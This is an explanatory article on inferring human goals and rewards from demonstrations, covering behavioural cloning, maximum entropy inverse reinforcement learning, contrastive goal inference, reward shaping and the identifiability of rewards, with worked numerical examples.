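# Inferring human goals from demonstrations and video: few-shot goal inference and adversarial reward estimation

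## Goals, rewards and demonstrations

Goal inference means working out what a person wants from what they do. In robotics and machine learning, it is part of imitation learning, in which a machine learns a task from examples of someone performing it. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) observe in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* that many people can demonstrate a task they could not program. A machine can copy the movements it has watched, or it can try to infer the goal behind them and pursue that goal with whatever movements suit it.

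Suppose a robot's camera records a person putting a fork down to the right of a plate, and the robot then has to do the job at a table where the plate stands 30 centimetres further left. The recording fits three possible goals equally well. If the person wanted the fork beside the plate, the robot should put it 30 centimetres left of where it went before. If the person wanted the fork at a particular spot on the table, the robot should put it at the old spot, which is now well away from the plate. If the goal was the movement itself, as in a dance or a physiotherapy exercise, the robot's arm should trace the same path wherever the fork ends up.

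The fork and plate example comes from *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning*, in which Xie, Singh and colleagues (2018) taught a robot to recognise success at a new task from a few pictures. They note that for tasks like laying a table, the relative positions of objects matter a great deal and the robot's pose does not matter at all. Their system could learn this pattern only because they had first trained it on examples from many other tasks.

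### The terms

Most of the formal methods describe a task as a Markov decision process, a model in which the next situation depends only on the present one and on what the learner does now. In the case of the fork, its parts are these:

- The state describes the situation at one moment: where the fork, the plate and the arm are, and whether the gripper is closed.
- An action is what the robot does in one time step, such as turning its elbow joint by two degrees. The dynamics of the environment then determine the next state, or the probability of each possible next state.
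- A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.
- A reward is a number for a state, or for a state and an action together. Each reading of the fork case has its own: 1 whenever the fork lies just right of the plate and 0 otherwise; 1 whenever the fork lies at a fixed point on the table and 0 otherwise; or a penalty that grows as the arm strays from the recorded path.
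- The discount, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its face value. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives after 100 steps counts for about 37 per cent, so a robot that dawdles scores worse than one that does not.
- A demonstration is a recorded run of the task by a person or another expert: a first state, the action taken there, the state that followed, and so on to the end.

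The value of a policy is its expected discounted total reward, E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …], where s₀, s₁ and s₂ are the successive states, R is the reward function and γ is the discount factor.

Reinforcement learning takes the reward as given and searches for a policy of high value. The learner acts, observes the new state and the reward, and shifts its policy towards the actions that led to higher totals. With enough trials, a robot arm can find a way of placing a fork that nobody showed it. But somebody has to supply the reward, which is often the hard part. Xie and colleagues point out that for tasks such as pouring or opening a door, engineers have fitted scales, thermal cameras and accelerometers to measure whether the robot was succeeding. A reward for driving is even harder to specify. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) lists some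 of the things a driver trades off on a highway, including following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and pedestrians, and a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, but neither felt able to write down how much weight each factor should get.

### Copying the actions

Behavioural cloning does not use a reward. It fits a policy by supervised learning, with each recorded state as the input and the action the person took there as the correct output. It therefore needs no trial and error and no model of the person's goal. In 1988 the ALVINN project at Carnegie Mellon University used this method to steer a vehicle from camera images, with a neural network that had one hidden layer.

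Small errors can compound when the policy runs by itself. If the gripper drifts a centimetre to the left, and the person's hand never did that, no demonstration covers the robot's new state. The next action is close to a guess and may well carry the arm further off. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound on this compounding error. Let ε be the probability that the policy departs from the expert's action, measured on states that the expert visited, and let the task last T steps. If every slip stayed isolated, the learner would make about Tε mistakes. But one slip can leave it in unfamiliar states for all the remaining steps, so each of the T chances to slip may lead to up to T further mistakes, and the bound becomes T²ε. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the expected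 number of mistakes rises from 0.1 to as many as 10. Some tasks do show this quadratic growth.

DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) addresses this problem by having the expert label new data during training. The learner runs its current policy, the expert labels the states it reached with the actions the expert would have taken there, and the learner trains again on all the data collected so far. After enough rounds, the extra cost is about uTε, where ε is now the error on the states the learner itself visits and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of finishing the task under expert control. If an expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps, u stays small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T, but if the mistake is irrecoverable, u can itself grow with T and the advantage disappears. The method also requires an expert to label states throughout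 training, which is much more work than providing a recording.

How much an imitator's errors compound depends on the kind of action. When actions are discrete, such as chess moves or words in a sentence, the growth is at most polynomial in the length of the task, and in some settings the right training loss removes it. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the growth can be exponential when actions are continuous, such as the forces in a robot arm. On some tasks, an imitator that learns a smooth, deterministic policy from expert data alone has an execution error that exceeds its error on the training data by a factor exponential in the number of steps. This can happen even when the system is stable, so that disturbances die away by themselves.

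Their proof uses two systems that look the same in the demonstrations. Each system has an expert policy that keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would imitate either expert poorly. Any smooth policy that imitates well therefore destabilises one of the two. In their simulations, policies that commit to a short sequence of actions at a time did much better than plain cloning. They also proved that cloning is safe when the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) builds on both results.

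### Inferring a reward and then pursuing it

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from behaviour and looks for a reward on which that behaviour scores well. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure as a loop that adjusts the reward to better explain the demonstrations, trains a policy on the adjusted reward, and repeats until the reward and policy converge. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) describes an early success in helicopter flight. Researchers inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 flight features from recorded flights, then used reinforcement learning on the resulting reward to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

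Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes a lot of computation because many of its algorithms solve a whole reinforcement learning problem each time they revise the reward. Ho and Ermon (2016) set out to avoid this in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, which gets its training signal from a discriminator, a classifier trained to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's. Reinforcement learning also requires practice runs, which may be slow or dangerous on a real machine. Finally, demonstrations rarely identify a single correct reward, since many different rewards fit the same behaviour.

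Ho and Ermon argue that IRL avoids compounding error because an inferred reward ranks whole runs of behaviour, whereas cloning fits one step at a time. But the lower bound of Simchowitz and colleagues also applies to IRL that never acts in the environment while learning. Protection against compounding error comes from practice in the environment, where a learner will sometimes drift off course, collect less reward, and learn how to get back.

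A learned reward can also transfer to new situations. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that should cross a city quickly and has an expert's routes to learn from. Cloning can teach it to turn right at a certain junction, which is no help at a junction the expert never reached. A learned reward might favour roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, and the robot can apply that preference to streets outside the demonstrations. Arora and Doshi credit a more general form of the argument to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A policy depends on how the environment responds to actions, so even a slight change, such as noisier motors, can make it unusable. A reward that concerns only what is desirable still applies, and the learner can work out a new policy for it. Such a reward can also transfer between bodies. A person's arm movements are of little use to a robot with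 different joints, but the robot can still pursue the same goal, such as having the fork to the right of the plate.

This is an argument that a reward can transfer if it is the right one. If the robot had inferred that the goal was the fixed spot on the table, it would repeat that mistake at every other table, and better planning would only make it reach the wrong spot more reliably. Abbeel and Ng are also cautious, calling it a "presupposition" of reinforcement learning that the reward is the most transferable definition of a task. If conditions will stay close to those of the demonstrations and nobody needs the reward for anything else, Ho and Ermon's objection is persuasive. They question the need to learn a reward, since it explains the expert's behaviour but does not directly specify how the learner should act.

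### What the learner gets to see

The recordings discussed so far include the actions, which makes them the most informative kind of evidence. For a robot, this usually means that a person steered it by remote control while a log recorded the motor commands along with the camera images. Basic behavioural cloning needs the actions because they are the outputs it learns to predict.

Video of a person at work shows how the scene changed, but not the commands that produced the changes. The learner has to work out which of its own actions would produce similar changes, and a human hand may look nothing like a gripper. The missing commands matter less for inferring a reward. Abbeel and Ng's method uses only the sequence of states, because its reward depends only on the state.

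Pictures of success also leave out how to achieve it. A person photographs a few tables with the fork in its proper place, and the learner sees only the finished job. If the plate stands somewhere different in each picture and the fork is always to its right, the learner can still rule out a fixed spot on the table as the goal, which one full demonstration leaves open. Pictures don't show what matters along the way, such as not dragging the fork through the butter.

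For language models, a demonstration is a written example in which a person writes the answer the model should give to a question. The state is the text so far and the action is the next word or piece of a word, so the example shows every action, but not the writer's reasons for preferring that answer to another.

### Intentions and outcomes

None of these records shows a goal directly, and what takes up most of a record isn't necessarily what the person wanted most. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach, 2025) gives the example of someone who takes a six-hour flight to attend a three-hour wedding. The traveller flies only to get to the wedding, but a learner that rewarded each state in proportion to the time spent in it would wrongly give the flight twice the reward of the wedding. It would make the same mistake with the fork, which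 is in mid-air for most of the recording.

To avoid the mistake, a learner has to work out which goal would make the whole sequence sensible, allowing for some goals taking much longer to reach than others. Outcomes can also mislead when the person fails. If the person drops the fork on the floor, the floor was presumably not the goal. Abbeel and Ng allow for such failures by assuming that the expert is trying to do well on some reward function but may not succeed.

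### Where the idea came from

Osa and colleagues trace the inference of hidden objectives back to control theory and Kalman's 1964 work on inverse optimal control. In 1998, Russell posed the problem as inverse reinforcement learning. He hoped it could be used not only to teach robots but also to model human and animal behaviour, whose rewards are hard to specify by hand.

Two years later Andrew Ng and Russell published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which characterised the set of all rewards that make a given policy optimal. This set is large and always includes the useless reward that is zero everywhere, so Ng and Russell proposed picking a reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. They gave three algorithms for choosing a reward. Two require the expert's complete policy, and the third works from a finite number of recorded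 runs.

Abbeel and Ng turned this into a way of learning a task. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether the car has just hit something or is in the middle lane. A policy's value is then the same weighted sum of its expected discounted feature totals. If the learner's totals are within a distance ε of the expert's, their values differ by at most ε for any set of weights of length 1 or less, including the expert's true weights. The learner can therefore do nearly as well as the expert under the expert's true reward without identifying that reward. This guarantee applies only to the environment in which the learner matched the totals. On a different road, the weights it happened to find may favour driving that the expert would never have chosen.

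## Working out which goal best explains a demonstration

Instead of settling on one set of reward weights, as Abbeel and Ng's method does, a learner can consider several goals the person might have and calculate how probable each one is, given what the person did. Bayes' rule supplies the calculation:

P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the prior, the probability of the goal before anyone saw the demonstration. P(behaviour | goal) comes from a behavioural model, an assumption about how a person with that goal would act. Multiplying the two for each goal and scaling the results to add up to 1 gives the posterior.

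One possible behavioural model is a person who always takes the best action. It breaks down quickly, because a single clumsy movement would reduce the probability of the true goal to zero. Most methods use the Boltzmann model instead, which treats people as noisily rational. Better actions are more likely, but any action is possible:

P(action a | state s, goal g) = exp(β Q_g(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q_g(s, a′))

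Here Q_g(s, a) is the total reward the person expects under goal g after taking action a in state s, and the sum runs over every action a′ available in s. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0, all actions are equally likely. If one action is worth 1 more than another, the person takes it about 2.7 times as often at β = 1 and 7.4 times as often at β = 2. People also make systematic mistakes that this model does not describe.

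### Whole paths instead of single actions

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the exponential rule to whole paths. They started from Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the learner's feature totals match the expert's. Many probability distributions over paths meet it, and some of them favour particular paths for no reason found in the data. Ziebart and colleagues chose the distribution with the highest entropy, which is the one least committed to any particular path. If nothing in the environment is random, it has a simple form:

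P(path τ | goal g) = exp(R_g(τ)) / Z_g

R_g(τ) is the total reward of path τ under goal g, and Z_g is the number that makes the probabilities of all paths add up to 1. Two paths with the same reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by about 2.7.

Action-level and path-level models can assign different probabilities to the same routes. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch of road before they split. There are two options at A, and the action-level model gives each 50 per cent, so the separate route gets 50 per cent and the other two get 25 per cent each. On the way back, the junctions come in a different order, so the probabilities change even though the routes are the same. The path-level model gives each route a third in both directions. Ziebart and colleagues point out that under the action-level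 model the best behaviour may not be the most probable.

When outcomes are partly random, their formula also multiplies in the probability of each transition and is then only an approximation. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, handles randomness by letting each action depend only on what has happened so far. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it the most popular formulation of IRL.

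### What else the person could have done

Putting the path model into Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

P(g | τ) ∝ P(g) × exp(R_g(τ) − log Z_g)

Any transition probabilities in the path model drop out because they are the same for every goal. The remaining terms are the prior, the reward the demonstration earned under goal g, and the partition function Z_g. Z_g is the sum of exp(R_g) over every path the person could have taken. It is large when many paths would have scored well, so subtracting its logarithm lowers the score of goals that are easy to satisfy by accident.

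Suppose a person could put a fork in any of 100 places on a table and puts it just to the right of the plate. The goal could be to have the fork in exactly that place or anywhere on the table. If success is worth 3 and failure 0, the demonstration earns 3 under both goals, so reward alone cannot separate them. But Z is e³ + 99, or about 119, for the exact place, and 100e³, or about 2,009, for anywhere on the table. With equal priors, the exact place gets a probability of about 0.94, because someone who only wanted the fork on the table would probably have put it somewhere else.

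The correction can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a demonstration earns 2.0 under goal A, where log Z is 2.5, and 2.5 under goal B, where log Z is 3.7. Subtracting log Z gives corrected scores of −0.5 and −1.2. With equal priors, A's probability is e^−0.5 / (e^−0.5 + e^−1.2), or about 0.67. A learner that ignored Z would compare e^2.0 with e^2.5, give A a probability of about 0.38, and pick B.

Z can't always distinguish two goals. As long as the plate never moves, "right of the plate" and "this spot on the table" give every path the same reward and so have the same Z. The posterior then equals the prior, which the learner may have to get from other tasks.

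### How people read goals

People seem to make similar inferences when they watch each other. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that an observer has a mental model of how people plan and runs it backwards, from actions to goals. To test this, they showed 16 participants short animations of a dot moving through a maze and told them the dot was an alien heading for one of three marked goals. Each animation stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. The computer model used the action-level Boltzmann rule and gave the alien a small penalty for every step until it arrived.

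A wall stood between the alien and the goals, and in some mazes it had a gap. When the wall was solid, walking around it fitted goals A and B about equally well. When there was a gap, participants who saw the same walk rated B much lower, because an alien heading for B could have gone straight through. In the path-level formula, the gap adds good routes to B, which raises Z for B.

Over all 99 animations, the predictions of a model that let the alien change its goal on the way had a correlation of 0.97 with the average ratings. A version with one fixed goal reached 0.82. When the alien went around the wall and then turned sharply towards B, participants switched to B at once, while the fixed-goal model still gave A the higher probability. The posterior above also assumes one goal from start to finish, so it may make the same mistake.

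A much cruder rule, that the alien wanted whichever goal it had just moved towards, did nearly as well, reaching 0.96. The difference came from a few trials in which the latest steps fitted both A and B. Participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B in these trials because of the earlier detour, while the two were about equally likely under the crude rule. These trials are the experiment's best evidence that people weigh the whole path. In a second experiment, 16 participants saw the full path and judged what the alien had wanted at an earlier moment. The changing-goal model reached 0.95, the crude rule 0.91 and the fixed-goal model 0.57.

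The mazes were simple, with every goal visible and labelled. Researchers have since extended the approach. According to *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, such models infer beliefs, preferences, costs and habits, among other things, much as human observers do.

### Learning the reward

So far the candidate goals have come with their rewards attached. Maximum entropy IRL can also learn the reward, by looking for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the log-probability of a demonstration is its weighted feature total minus log Z. Differentiating with respect to the weights gives the learning rule:

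change in weights ∝ (expert's average feature totals) − (current model's expected feature totals)

The rule raises the reward where the expert goes and lowers it where the current model goes. If taxi drivers cover more motorway miles than the model predicts, motorway miles become more rewarding. Learning stops when the model's totals match the expert's, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee holds here too. In an environment without randomness, the problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck at a poor local solution.

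Ziebart and colleagues tried this on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described a route, such as its miles of each road type and its number of hard left turns. The researchers gave the path-level model the start and end of 7,403 trips it had not trained on. Its most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 77.3 per cent for the action-level model and 72.4 per cent for a model that picked the fastest route. The path-level model was only slightly better than the action-level model on this measure, but it gave the drivers' actual routes nearly three times the probability, on geometric average.

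The same model can guess where a taxi is going. For a driver who started at A and has reached B, the posterior for a destination is

P(destination | route so far) ∝ P(destination) × Z(B to destination) / Z(A to destination)

The ratio compares the routes still open to the driver with those open at the start. In one example, the driver heads west, which is such a poor way to reach three eastern destinations that they become very unlikely. Which of the other two destinations is more likely depends mostly on the prior.

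### Why Z is hard to compute

The number of paths grows exponentially with their length. Three choices at each of 30 junctions give about 200 trillion routes. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by working backwards. Each final state gets a Z of 1. For any earlier state, Z is the sum, over the available actions, of exp(reward) times the Z of the state each action leads to. An action's probability is its term in this sum divided by the state's Z. A forward pass through the network then turns these probabilities into expected visits, which the learning rule uses.

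The amount of computation now depends on the number of states and steps, which is manageable for a road map. Even so, Ziebart and colleagues used a fixed time horizon as an approximation, and in the taxi study they counted only a smaller class of reasonably good routes. An exact algorithm in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) learned better rewards than the approximate ones and was still fast enough for a large dataset of real driving.

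Working backwards requires a pass over every state, and a robot has far too many. Ten positions for each of seven joints make 10 million combinations, before counting speeds, objects or camera images. Learners usually sample states instead. The learning rule depends only on the current model's average behaviour, so a learner can run a policy trained on the current reward and record the states it visits. However, it must then go back to retraining the policy after each update.

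### Practising first and inferring the goal later

Wantlin and colleagues avoid calculating Z by training a neural network to output the posterior directly. Their method, contrastive inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), lets a simulated robot practise without demonstrations or rewards from people. The practice has three parts:

- The program chooses a goal. It estimates how densely the states visited so far are packed together, and sets the most isolated one as the next target.
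- A policy tries to reach the target. It learns from a contrastive score, which comes from telling states that really followed an action apart from states drawn at random. A high score means that the action makes the target much more likely than usual. The policy also gets a bonus for randomness, which keeps its behaviour in line with the maximum entropy model.
- A second network looks at the recorded run and predicts which target the policy was pursuing. The program knows the right answer, because it set the target itself.

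This accounts for Z without computing it. If runs towards many different targets pass through the same doorway, the training data includes many examples in which the doorway was not the goal, so the network learns to treat passing through it as weak evidence that it is the goal. After training, the robot infers the goal from a single demonstration and runs its policy towards it, with no more practice.

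Wantlin and colleagues prove that this procedure is consistent, meaning it recovers the correct distribution over the demonstrator's goals. The proof assumes that the demonstrator acts according to the maximum entropy model and that practice goals and demonstrated goals come from the same prior. The second assumption does not strictly hold in their experiments because the program picks its own practice goals, and they attribute part of the shortfall in its scores to that mismatch.

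They contrast CIRL with forward-backward (FB) representations, another way of preparing an agent before it knows its task. When imitating an expert, the FB method they analyse rewards each state according to the expert's discounted time there, which is the mistake in the wedding example. Their counterexample has two states. In the first, one action stays put and the other moves to the second state with probability one half. The second state has no exit. An expert who wants to reach the second state always tries to move. But with a discount factor of 0.5, two thirds of the expert's discounted time falls in the first state, so FB gives that state the higher reward and its policy never leaves. A learner that takes Z into account uses the fact that an expert who wanted the first state would never have tried to move.

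This counterexample works only for discount factors below two thirds, far below the 0.99 common in practice. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same mistake occurs if each attempt to move has less than about a 1 per cent chance of success. The problem therefore mainly affects goals that take a long time to reach. The counterexample also does not cover the other ways FB models can imitate.

The imitation score is the imitator's total reward divided by the expert's. CIRL beat FB on a two-jointed arm, an arm that pushes an object and a four-legged walker, and came close to a perfect score on the first. It also beat a simple program that copies the expert's action from the most similar recorded state, which scored below 20 per cent on the harder tasks. Wantlin and colleagues trained each type of policy with only one random seed, so the results don't show how much scores vary between training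 runs. The experts for these tasks were also trained by contrastive reinforcement learning, which may have made them easier for CIRL to imitate.

Better goal inference explains only part of CIRL's lead over FB. When Wantlin and colleagues gave FB the goal that CIRL had inferred, FB improved but still did worse, so CIRL's policies must also have been better at reaching goals. FB also lacked the ready-made dataset it normally learns from. Taking the last state of the demonstration as the goal works well on tasks where the expert reaches the goal and stays there, but it fails for a jump, which ends back on the ground.

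CIRL's main limitation is that it can represent a task only as a target state. For CIRL to imitate running and jumping, Wantlin and colleagues had to add height and velocity to the goal description. With that change, CIRL again did better than FB. In principle, any reward can be expressed as a target state if the state holds enough information, but such a state can be hard to design. If a robot must lay the fork without dragging it through the butter, the state would have to record whether the fork had touched the butter.

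Splitting a demonstration into a series of target states would capture more of the route, but Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025) warn in *Zero-Shot Offline Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport* that this can make an agent short-sighted, because what it does to reach the next target may hurt its chances later. Their method instead tries to match how often the agent visits each state over the whole task to how often the expert does.

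## Different rewards that explain the same behaviour

An agent can match how often the expert visits each state without working out what the expert wanted. It does need to work this out if it will use the inferred reward somewhere else, but demonstrations alone are not enough. Even if the agent had watched long enough to know the expert's policy exactly in every state, many different rewards would still fit that policy.

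Ng and Russell's zero reward explains any behaviour, because every policy earns the same total under it and is therefore optimal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) note in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that any constant reward has the same effect. The noisily rational models rule these rewards out, because under these models a person with nothing to gain would act at random.

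Rescaling is harder to detect. Doubling every reward doubles every policy's total and leaves the policies' ranking unchanged. A noisily rational person chooses more reliably when the rewards are larger, but someone with twice the reward and half the β behaves exactly as they would with the original values. The learner can recover the scale only if β is already known. This rarely matters in practice, since a robot that earns 2 for placing a fork does the same thing as one that earns 1, as long as all its other rewards are doubled too.

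### Shaping

Shaping can do real damage. It takes any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, called a potential, and changes the reward for going from state s to state s′ to

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole run, the added terms come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Every term cancels except −Φ(s₀). The learner doesn't control where it starts, so every policy's total reward changes by the same amount and the best policy is still the best.

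Engineers originally used shaping to speed up learning by rewarding a robot for progress along the way. Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a 1998 failure in which two researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. Without discounting, a bonus derived from a potential would have summed to zero over each lap.

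Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. Take any set of states, any set of actions, any discount factor γ and any bonus F(s, a, s′). They call F potential-based if some real-valued function Φ of the state satisfies F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for all s, a and s′. Their theorem has two parts:

- Sufficiency: if F is potential-based, every optimal policy for the reward R + F is also optimal for R, and vice versa, whatever R and the transition probabilities are.
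- Necessity: if F is not potential-based, there are transition probabilities and a reward R for which no optimal policy for R + F is optimal for R.

When γ = 1, the theorem also requires that every policy eventually reaches a final state where no more reward is available, and the formula need not hold for moves that start there. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a sufficient condition for tasks that end, which is that Φ is zero in every final state. Otherwise the cancellation leaves a term that depends on when the task ends. For example, adding 1 to the reward for every step is harmless if the steps go on forever, but a robot laying a table would learn never to finish.

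The necessity part applies when a designer wants a guarantee without knowing the transitions or R. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends it to some cases where the designer knows which transitions are possible. For a single environment and reward, many other changes are also safe, such as lowering the reward for an action that was already suboptimal. Shaping is therefore only part of the ambiguity in IRL.

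### A blocked route

A small example shows the problem. A robot can reach a goal by a left route that takes two moves or a right route that takes three, and it can't stop or turn back once it has set off. It gets a reward of 1 for arriving and 0 for every other move, and the discount factor is 0.9. The left route is therefore worth 0.9 and the right route 0.9², or 0.81, so the expert goes left.

The advantage of an action is its value minus the value of the best action in the same state. At the start, going left has an advantage of 0 and going right has an advantage of −0.09. Every later move has an advantage of 0, because only one move is available. If the learner infers a reward equal to the expert's advantage, that reward explains the demonstrations perfectly, since going left earns 0 in total and going right earns −0.09. It is the true reward after shaping, with Φ(s) set to the best total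 reward obtainable from s, but it gives no reward for reaching the goal.

Then a wall blocks the left route, so a robot pushing left stays where it is. Under the inferred reward, each push earns 0 and going right still earns −0.09, so a robot trained on this reward pushes against the wall forever. Under the true reward, pushing also earns 0, but going right earns 0.81.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers shaping terms that depend on the state the robot actually reaches. If the robot pushes left and stays at the start, the full formula gives 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09 for each push. Over an endless run, the discounted total is −0.9, so going right would be better. But the learner's data included no pushes that failed to move the robot. It stored a reward of 0 for "left at the start", which is correct only if pushing left moves the robot.

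| Reward | Go left (open) | Go right | Push against the wall forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Advantage, stored by state and action | 0 | −0.09 | 0 |
| Shaped reward that also depends on the next state | 0 | −0.09 | −0.9 |

### The feasible set

The feasible set contains all the rewards consistent with the observed behaviour under the chosen behavioural model. If we model the demonstrator as a perfect expert, the set contains every reward under which the expert's policy earns the highest possible total reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat each piece of evidence as a constraint on the reward. A person's statement that one run was better than another is also a constraint, and combining constraints leaves only the rewards that satisfy all of them.

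For the maximum entropy model, a formula describes the whole set. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a result that writes every reward for states and actions that fits a policy π as

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

Here λ sets how much the expert values randomness, and v can be any function of the state. Each choice of v gives exactly one reward, so in a maze with 49 squares the expert's behaviour leaves 49 numbers undetermined. Setting v to zero gives the reward λ log π(a | s), which is the expert's policy rewritten as a reward. Cloning would have learned everything in this reward, so inferring a reward does not by itself give the learner anything that transfers better than a copy of the behaviour.

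The size of the set depends on the behavioural model. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) derives this for the standard models, assuming that the learner knows the policy exactly and that the model is right. Besides shaping, its results involve redistribution, which moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's expected reward. Redistribution can also give any reward to an outcome that never happens, such as "push left and stay put" before the wall went up.

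| Behavioural model | What behaviour leaves open | What the learner can recover in the same environment |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, with known β | Shaping and redistribution | The order of all policies, from best to worst |
| Maximum causal entropy, with known λ | Shaping and redistribution | The order of all policies, from best to worst |
| Perfect expert who uses every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | The optimal policies, but usually not the order of the rest |
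| Perfect expert who may leave out some optimal actions | More than the above | Not always the full set of optimal policies |

A perfect expert reveals less about their reward than a noisy one. If someone always goes left, we learn only that left is better, but if they occasionally go right, we can also infer how much better left is, because in the Boltzmann model the ratio of left to right choices depends on the difference in value.

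The ambiguity does little harm if the learner only needs to do the same task in the same environment, because the demonstrated policy is enough for that. It can do harm in other uses:

- If the learner must obey a new restriction, such as a limit on fuel, it may need to know which of the remaining policies is best. Demonstrations from a perfect expert usually don't settle this.
- If the learner moves to an environment that responds differently to its actions, two rewards that agreed before may recommend different policies.
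- If the learner discounts the future differently from the expert, shaping terms no longer cancel.
- If someone wants to know what the expert actually values, a reward that merely reproduces the behaviour may give a misleading answer.

Skalse and Abate illustrate the second case with a slippery grid. An agent that tries to move right ends up to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, each with probability one third, and the other directions work similarly. Suppose one reward assigns 1 to each of those three outcomes, while another assigns −1 to moving straight right and 2 to each diagonal. Both give an average of 1 for trying to move right. If both assign the negated values to the corresponding moves to the left, they are indistinguishable on the slippery grid. If the grid stops being slippery and every move goes straight, the first reward leads the agent right and the second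 leads it left.

Two rewards that explain the same behaviour under one discount factor may not do so under another. Suppose an expert can go to a destination directly or make a one-step detour, and the reward is changed by adding 90 for starting the detour and subtracting 100 at the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the changes cancel, because 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. With 0.99, they lower the detour's return by 9, which could easily outweigh the real reward.

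Skalse and Abate proved that these failures can be as bad as possible. If the transition probabilities differ in even one state, the feasible set contains rewards as far apart in the new environment as any two rewards can be, on a distance measure that tracks worst-case loss. The same holds for any difference in the discount factor, unless actions don't affect what happens next. This worst case is taken over the whole feasible set, which includes very contrived rewards. Skalse and Abate note that the learner may do much better if the true reward is probably simple and the algorithm favours simple rewards.

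Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that a reward inferred from one expert does transfer approximately to environments that are similar enough. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result because Skalse and Abate let the shaping term grow until it dominates the true reward, while Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit the size of the rewards and measure the loss in absolute terms.

### Demonstrations in more than one environment

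In the blocked-route example, a second demonstration recorded after the wall went up would rule out the advantage reward, because the expert would go right. Rolland and colleagues give an exact condition for when two environments are enough. They assume that the experts follow the maximum entropy model, share a reward, and act in environments that differ in transition probabilities, discount factor, or both.

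Each expert leaves one free number per state, so two experts leave 2|S| unknowns, where |S| is the number of states. Since both experts have the same reward, each state-action pair gives an equation linking the unknowns. Let T¹ₐ and T²ₐ be the tables of transition probabilities for action a in the two environments, and let I be the identity matrix. The reward is identifiable up to an added constant if and only if the matrix formed by vertically stacking the blocks [I − γ₁T¹ₐ, I − γ₂T²ₐ] for all actions has rank 2|S| − 1. In the 49-square maze, the required rank is 97 rather than 98 because the constant cannot be determined from any number of experts.

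If part of the state changes by itself, like the weather, the learner can't fully identify the reward, however many experts it watches. A bonus for sunny days would not change anyone's behaviour, so no behaviour can reveal it. Such a bonus is also harmless as long as the learner can't control the weather.

Narrowing the range of possible rewards also makes the true reward easier to identify. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, having fewer features helps. Some adversarial IRL methods limit the reward to a function of the state, which can make it identifiable from a single environment under further conditions.

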